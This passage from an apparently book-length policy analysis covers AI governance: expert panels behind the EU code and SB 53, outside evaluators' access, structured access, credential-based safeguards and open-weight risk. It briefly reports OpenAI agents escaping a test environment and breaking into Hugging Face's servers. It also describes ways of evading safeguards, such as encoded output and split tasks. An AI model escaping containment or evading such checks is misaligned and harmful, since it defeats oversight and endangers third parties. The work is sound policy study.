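It could also reserve seats for each purpose. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, does this for a body that will plan a public computing cluster. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the body has 14 members: four from universities and national laboratories, four technology experts, three representatives of workers, and three representatives of groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Different officials appoint different members, which makes it harder for any one official to pack the body. California has not used this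 design for its safety rules.

### The European Union's code of practice

The largest trial so far of a wide pool of experts produced the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models but includes little detail on how to carry them out. The code supplies that detail. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a straightforward way to show that it is obeying the Act.

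#### Who got in, and who held the pen

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, issued an open call for participants on 30 July 2024. Model providers, other companies, academics, civil-society groups and independent experts could apply. According to the European Commission, everyone eligible who responded joined a plenary. Nearly 1,000 people attended its first online meeting that September, and the number of participants eventually passed 1,400.

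Thirteen independent experts drafted the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of large-scale risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the absence of financial interests among the criteria. So the people who supplied knowledge were separate from the people who wrote the text, and only the writers had to be independent.

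Each draft went to the working groups, whose members could comment in a meeting or in writing within two weeks. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. By the end, there had been more than 1,600 submissions and 40 workshops, according to the European Commission.

Those numbers don't measure how much attention the comments got. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out three weeks later. If the 13 experts had divided the 354 submissions equally, each would have had about 27 to read while also rewriting the text. That is feasible but leaves little time to reply to anyone. The two-week limit for comments also favoured organisations with staff to spare, which a patients' group may not have.

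The European AI Office (2024) had planned to finish the code of practice in nine months. The final version came out in July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline and less than a month before the duties it explains took effect. Even so, the process took about a year, a third of the average for the negotiated American environmental rules that Coglianese studied.

#### The complaint about providers' workshops

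The chairs also met model providers in separate workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access. They said most other participants had to make their points in crowded online meetings and vote on which questions the chairs should answer.

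When the workshops began, the European Commission announced that the AI Office would keep them transparent by sharing high-level minutes with the whole plenary. There is also a legal argument for treating providers differently, because the Act lets the AI Office invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others have the lesser role of supporting the process. Providers also have to follow the code, and they know which of its measures would fail in practice.

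This is a better reason for holding the workshops than for keeping them secret. From high-level minutes under the Chatham House rule, a consumer group can learn that "providers" disliked a clause, but not which provider objected or what evidence it gave. If the purpose was to gather technical facts, the companies could have submitted most of them in writing for others to challenge.

It is harder to show that the access changed the result. Between the second and third drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of risks they might consider. Companies gained from this change, but the chairs could also have made it on their own judgement. But the final code keeps a requirement that many companies would rather avoid. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already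 shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. If providers had captured the process, they would probably have removed this requirement.

#### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

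A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for models already on the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

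Unlike the White House accord, the code therefore has a law behind it. Wide participation may have improved the text, but Meta still refused to sign. Enforcement will matter most for the companies that stayed out.

### Two smaller pools

#### California's working group

California tried a much smaller group. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, and asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The final report, published in June 2025, has 23 authors, all from those three institutions. Another 24 people reviewed a draft, including Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious uses.

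The group did well on independence, since no author listed an AI developer as an affiliation, but it did less well on range of knowledge. The co-leads thank early readers from computer science, economics, engineering, information, law and public policy. They list none from biology or medicine, although biological weapons are among the main dangers lawmakers had in mind. The public could comment on the draft but had no representatives in the group.

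Bommasani and colleagues set out principles and did not endorse a particular bill. State senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in early 2025, and he amended it in July to add transparency rules based on the report. Newsom signed it that September. The table compares the report's advice with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the law.

| The group's advice | What SB 53 does |
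|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model |
| Outsiders should assess the risks | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| The law should protect outside researchers who test models in good faith | It contains no such protection |
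| The law should protect whistleblowers, and might include contractors | It protects employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors |
| Developers should report serious incidents | They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The bill is weakest on outside assessment. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to meet opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes. The expert group's independence shielded its report from industry pressure but couldn't protect the bill, because the experts had finished their work before legislators bargained over the text. A government that wants independent advice to survive this bargaining could ask the experts to comment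 publicly on the final text, so that voters can see what was removed.

#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. It summarises the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of a panel to advise the writers, who have the final say over the content.

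Governments choose the advisers, so the panel gives countries without a frontier developer a voice that the White House accord does not. Their citizens are represented only as far as their governments speak for them. The panel's report makes no policy recommendations, which lowers the stakes and probably makes it easier for experts from rival countries to agree. But this leaves the hard choices to others, and two governments that accept all of the report's findings can still disagree about whether a company should need permission to release a model.

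These pools also overlap. Bengio chaired the EU working group on technical measures and reviewed the draft of the Californian report. Rishi Bommasani, one of California's two lead writers, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, were both vice-chairs in the EU process. They are well qualified, and a small field will always call on the same people, but the overlap means that the three documents are not fully independent opinions when they agree. Adding a hospital engineer to any of the groups would probably have widened its knowledge more than adding another AI policy scholar.

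### When the evidence is secret

All these groups worked mainly from public evidence. Executive Order 14409 creates a harder case because it uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities are dangerous enough to count. Most independent specialists have no security clearance, so they can't check whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

The government could give a few experts security clearances, and for some questions it should. But cleared experts cannot show the evidence to colleagues, which is how scientists usually find mistakes. Patients and workers would still be excluded even if the experts were cleared.

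The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu from October, suggests a compromise. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside with technical expertise can catch an error. The remedy would be to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are private non-profit or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government. Liu names four candidates:

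- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The Department of Defense would designate qualified centres as assessors. Agencies with clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

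The last point is an advantage over the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. But the centres are much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as a strength, and they would help the centres get started quickly. But a centre that depends on the department for its budget may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. It would help if another body chose the assessors, or if the assessors could report disagreements to Congress in secret.

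Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts. The time needed depends on what the centres assess. If they only check the benchmark, they can do so before any model arrives. If they check every model, they must finish within the review period of up to 30 days or delay the release.

The centres would also do little to fill gaps in knowledge outside computing. They are well suited to testing hacking ability, but testing biological risk would need different specialists. On balance, the proposal would clearly improve on letting one agency check itself, provided nobody mistakes it for public scrutiny.

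### Whether insiders can talk to outside experts

Even an outside expert with a clearance, a contract and a desk at the company depends on employees to explain its records. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether employees can safely do so.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate, and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

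#### The two accounts

The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts online. Korbak reported that the reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI gave it only orally and without details. Balesni recalled hearing that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much talk with outside safety organisations. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

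OpenAI gave a different reason in Wang's case, saying that Wang had opened an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove the access, and opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking to the press, and argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the METR investigation while the work was going on.

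OpenAI rejected this account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's public statement, which said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link it to METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

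Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published which rules the three broke or when, perhaps for good reasons such as confidentiality, and the three naturally want to defend their reputations. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a policy while doing what the job seems to require, especially if the policy is changing. They disagree most sharply over whether the rules were clear, and OpenAI could show that they were by publishing the ones that applied in August.

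The effect on other employees depends less on who is right, because an engineer who has read both accounts still doesn't know which conversations with METR were acceptable, and the safest response is to say less. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and doing so would help whichever account is correct.

#### What outside assessors may hear

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or to reduce what outside auditors could see. OpenAI did not stop working with METR. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

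The fear about narrow access looks better founded. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to what Altman promised. Its staff get six weeks on site and take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

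Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

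OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Some of the limits are reasonable. Requiring confirmation stops one employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, and assessors can say publicly when a restriction has affected their conclusions. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because the people with the most to fear, those who want to warn an assessor about a manager's decision, must first let the company know.

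California's SB 53 protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Legislators could add these, but they would have to guard against employees passing trade secrets or dangerous technical details to any group that calls itself an evaluator, perhaps by covering only organisations that the developer has already given access.

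## Degrees of access to an AI system

The outside assessors that OpenAI agreed to host in November 2026 see more of its models than a paying customer does, but less than an employee does. A developer has many options between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. These options differ in what the user can do, what the developer can observe, and whether the developer can later reverse the decision.

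### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open. The table adapts that range to the arrangements in use in 2026.

| Level | What the user can do | What the developer can observe | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees run, modify and retrain the model | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes |
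| Government or evaluator testing | Testers query the model, often before release and sometimes with safeguards off | Usually the queries and answers | Yes, but testers keep their results |
| Vetted partners | Approved organisations use capabilities that the public cannot | Queries, answers and which organisation sent them | Yes |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone sends requests and gets the answers that the safeguards allow | Queries and answers, but often little about the person | Yes |
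| Fine-tuning through a service | Customers train a hosted model further on their own examples | The examples, and how customers use the result | Yes, including the modified version |
| Open weights | Anyone runs, modifies and shares the model | Almost nothing after the download | No |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its own style, but the same process can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check both the examples and the resulting model.

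Open-weight models also vary in how much their developers release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes models with downloadable weights from fully open ones, which also come with source code and training data. Someone with only the weights can modify the model but can't repeat its training.

Levels of access differ in several ways, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. An evaluator may study a model's internal calculations for a week, while millions of customers use the model every day but see only its answers. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) therefore separates three choices: which parts of a system people can reach, what they may do with those parts, and which groups get that access.

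A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, then its strongest public model, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison was sending Fable 5 a test request every minute, and the requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m.

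The cutoff was fast but imprecise. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A developer can withdraw access selectively only if it knows who its users are. The developer also can't take back what users have already received, such as a program for breaking into a server.

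Access can also depend on how capable the model is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously, stronger ones for registered users, and frontier models for vetted organisations. This avoids restricting weak models because of the risks posed by strong ones. But a model could leave the top tier because competitors had overtaken it, and it would still be just as useful to an attacker unless defences had improved.

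### GPT-2's staged release

The first prominent public test of restricted access was OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. OpenAI published a small version in February and withheld the larger ones, which it thought people could more easily misuse, for example to write convincing fake news. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the plan as a staged release, with time between the stages to study risks and benefits. OpenAI released the full model in November.

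| Month in 2019 | Number of weights in the newly released model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that OpenAI let study the full model before its release. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but it had estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

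In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not know about every threat. It was also more inclined to release the full model because it found the model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already available. This argument is reasonable for a single step, but a developer that compares each model only with the one before can justify a series of small steps that add up to a large one.

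The delay was also becoming less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and might have to create their own. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

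The staged release had some success as an example, since the Allen Institute also staged the release of its own model, Grover. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February, and a lack of visible misuse would be expected whether the precautions worked or were never needed.

### Structured access

Staged release still ended with a file that anyone could download. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed a different approach, which researchers now call structured access. Brundage and colleagues had sketched part of it in 2018 as central-access licensing.

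Shevlane classed the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. This works for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but it works badly for knowledge of how to do something, because no portion of that knowledge supports only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its output could be offensive. Users who found a substitute for the code online could use the full model, while others could not use it at all.

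The alternative starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information to itself, much as a keycard opens a door without showing anyone how to make the lock. Shevlane's scheme has three parts:

1. The developer controls use. It can build limits into the model, or set rules about who may use it and for what. To keep a language model out of medical diagnosis, for instance, it could turn away customers who want it for that purpose instead of removing medicine from the training data.
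2. The developer prevents modification. Otherwise a user could retrain the model until the built-in limits disappeared.
3. The developer prevents copying. It keeps the weights and training code private, protects its servers against theft, and caps the number of queries so that nobody can cheaply train an imitation on the model's answers.

The second and third parts protect the first, which is why hosting matters so much. When a provider hosts the model, users never hold the weights and so cannot retrain them, and the provider can still change the rules after release.

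Structured access is possible on a user's own machine, but Shevlane called it "an uphill struggle". A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or make them so sensitive that any change ruins the model's performance. A determined attacker may still get past such defences. These defences make most sense where the model can't run on remote servers, as in a self-driving car without a reliable internet connection.

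Since 2022, much of the control over how AI systems are used has moved from reviewing the applications built on a model to screening individual requests. In Shevlane's main example, GPT-3, OpenAI approved the applications that companies built and discouraged open-ended chatbots. Such chatbots have since become a standard product, and a company can't approve every purpose in advance when people may ask about anything.

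Developers also now give different users different safeguards on the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share one underlying model. When a request to Fable 5 appears to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 would go to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for the latest Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

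### Deciding request by request

A safeguard that relies only on the text of a request cannot verify who sent it, because any user can falsely write "I am a vaccine researcher." *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes considering the content together with the user's verified credentials, which are harder to fake.

As the model begins to answer, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the answer falls into a risk category such as advanced virology. If it does, the system checks whether the user holds the credentials for that category. For high-risk subjects, Wybitul suggests requiring an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Most questions would need no credentials.

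Suppose a scientist at an accredited laboratory and a student both ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer could help someone design a vaccine, or a virus that escapes the immune system. If the classifier labels the answer as advanced virology with high confidence, the system refuses the student's request and explains which credentials are needed. The laboratory has already confirmed the scientist's affiliation, so the system gives the scientist the full answer and keeps a record of it.

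If the classifier's result is uncertain, the student also gets the answer, but the system logs it for review. If either of them asks outright how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, the system refuses, because Wybitul treats that request as clearly harmful whoever makes it.

Anthropic's arrangement in 2026 was similar but less strict with students. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred questions about virology and toxicology. A student who asks Fable such a question gets an answer from an Opus model instead. A laboratory in the life sciences programme can use Mythos, with safeguards designed for professional research. Sending the student to a weaker model is kinder than refusing, but it is safe only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

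#### Misclassification

Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms when dangerous subjects are rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million answers contain advanced virology, and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time in both directions. It catches 990 of those answers but also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000, so about 91% of its alarms are false. These figures are invented, but any provider with far more ordinary users than virologists faces the same problem.

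A developer can let fewer harmful requests through by blocking more harmless ones, or do the reverse. Anthropic chose the first for Fable 5, deliberately setting its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked routine coding requests more often.

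By September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 users look for software flaws, though not write programs to exploit them. Fewer blocked requests can therefore result from a better classifier or a more permissive policy, and outsiders need to know which.

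Wybitul also proposes a way to build the classifier into the model. Current systems often use a separate, smaller program as the classifier, and a clever user may get the main model to produce output that the classifier can't interpret, such as encoded text. Under Wybitul's design, developers would train a small module within the model to hold the specialist virology knowledge. The system would check the user's credentials whenever the model used that module. The underlying technique has shown promise in smaller models but still needs testing in large ones.

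#### Stolen credentials and split tasks

Verifying that a scientist works at a laboratory doesn't confirm that the scientist is the person using the account. Someone else could steal the password, and a dishonest employee could misuse their own access. Logs may reveal unusual behaviour, but often only after the system has given the answers. People already put considerable effort into evading account controls. For example, Anthropic describes industrial-scale attempts to copy its models' abilities through thousands of fake accounts.

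An attacker can also split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless individually. Wybitul argues that access controls stop this, because a person without credentials can't get answers to the specialist questions either. That is right if every important piece falls into a restricted category, but some pieces may be in any textbook, others may fall into the uncertain zone where the system answers first and reviews later, and an attacker can ask another company's model for the rest.

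Anthropic decided in June to keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy, and in September the company announced a system in which customers store the data themselves. Automated checks continue, but by default the customer does any human review. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to want this, but an attacker inside a customer organisation may face a reviewer who has never seen a similar attack elsewhere.

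### What outside researchers need

Someone studying whether a model is safe often needs more than its answers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of access they used and lacked. They sorted access into five types:

- sampling, which means sending many queries automatically and, ideally, seeing the probability of each possible next word
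- fine-tuning the model
- inspecting its internal calculations
- modifying those calculations, for example by switching off one part to see what changes
- background information, such as the training data, earlier versions and related models of other sizes

Access to a model's output probabilities helps researchers study rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the researcher can estimate how likely a given answer is even if it never appears in testing.

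None of the 44 papers on making models follow users' intentions or on explaining how models work relied only on a hosted service's query interface. The researchers used their own organisation's models, open-weight models or both. Ordinary queries worked better for studies that tested what models could do. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that whether a project went ahead often depended on access.

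Missing information could also spoil a finished study. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer had never used it on that model.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface for trusted researchers. It would show probabilities, allow fine-tuning, provide related models, give more information about training and keep old versions available so that others could repeat a study. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggested that researchers send their analysis code to the developer and get back the results, which would give them deeper access to a model without giving them its weights.

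Progress since then has been patchy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that the available interfaces still lacked the depth and flexibility for much outside research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that even evaluators working with developers often got only a model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. These evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

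The code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data, fine-tuning and substantial information | A large jump in capability |
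| AL3 | Full access to internal calculations and comprehensive information | A release decision that depends on the result |

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A model's output probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and design, and an evaluator who learns how to defeat the safeguards could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting accounts and bringing evaluators on site. That seems plausible for a few evaluators under contract, but it would be harder for hundreds of university groups.

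OpenAI's embedded assessments offer more time, but only to four organisations. A university researcher without such an agreement must still choose between a closed model's ordinary interface and an open-weight model, which anyone can inspect but may behave differently from the strongest closed models.

Measures against copying a model can narrow the ordinary interface further. In September Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, because copiers used such edits to extract the reasoning. A safety researcher might want to make the same edit to test how the model reacts to a false history. Special accounts for researchers would solve this, but someone has to decide who gets one. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing people by priority fields may exclude those whose contributions nobody foresaw. A developer could reduce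 that risk by reserving some accounts for applicants outside its chosen fields.

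## Should powerful systems be open to everyone

If developers made their models available to everyone, nobody would need to decide which researchers get special accounts. That could mean letting anyone use a hosted model with safeguards or download the weights. The case for restricting downloads is stronger, because a developer can't take them back. But in April 2026 Anthropic also kept the public from using the hosted version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the dispute now covers both kinds of access.

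### The argument for restriction

The argument for holding a model back has four premises. Each of them faces a serious objection.

| Premise | Best objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The model adds materially to what an attacker could already do | Attackers already have search engines, hacking tools and older models |
| 2. Attackers gain more from it than defenders do | Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses first |
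| 3. Restriction delays attackers | Another developer will soon publish something as good |
| 4. The delay is worth its costs | Restriction concentrates power, harms research and leaves small organisations undefended |

The argument works only if all four hold, and they can hold for one danger but not another. For example, a model might help a hacker a great deal but add almost nothing to what a writer of fake reviews can already do.

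### What a model adds to existing tools

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, which is how much an open-weight model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. The paper gives the example of a language model that provides accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. Because people can also find such information on the internet, the model's answers alone are little evidence that it adds to the risk.

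Suppose that criminals who attack hospitals succeed in 2% of attempts with existing tools and in 3% with a new model. The model then adds one successful attack per 100 attempts, since two would have succeeded with existing tools. It may also make attacks cheap enough that criminals try more often. If they make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, successful attacks rise from 2 to 30, so the change in success rate alone can greatly understate the increase in harm.

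Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone assessing a danger to name the attacker and the method, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and show what risk those models add. They also ask the assessor to consider how defenders could adapt and to state any assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increase risk, though this didn't make them wrong.

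They also tried the method on two dangers. They rated the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws automatically as low, because hackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because open models let people with no expertise make such images and the safeguards were easy to remove.

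The low rating for hacking depended on two assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Both were reasonable in February 2024, but the second looks doubtful now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. In November, Geller (2026) reported on newly discovered flaws in connected devices, including some that bear on critical infrastructure, in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

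#### The December 2026 cyber evaluation

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on whether AI models could break into a well-secured company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, simulated a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but without a network account. Its only instruction was to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research systems.

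AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that nobody had deliberately planted a way into the Zero Energy cyber test, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

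The conditions of the test affect what anyone can conclude from these results.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Showed what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from the hosted service |
| Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Made the attack easier |
| A router error let the models pose as computers inside the network and skip the outer defences | Made the attack easier |
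| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked recent security updates | Probably made the attack easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, but unlike most companies |
| No human guided the models, and AISI could have given them better tools or more money | Made the attack harder |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. That is a good reason not to assume that any ChatGPT customer could get the same results. It is much less reassuring about open weights, because someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. If OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's weights, attackers would have something close to the version AISI tested.

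AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't directly measure marginal risk. That would take an uplift study, which compares similar attackers with and without the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions, so an attacker who could already use it would gain something new from either Astra model, at least against an unmonitored network.

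*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty labels may be rough, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, but Astra did much better than Sol on both.

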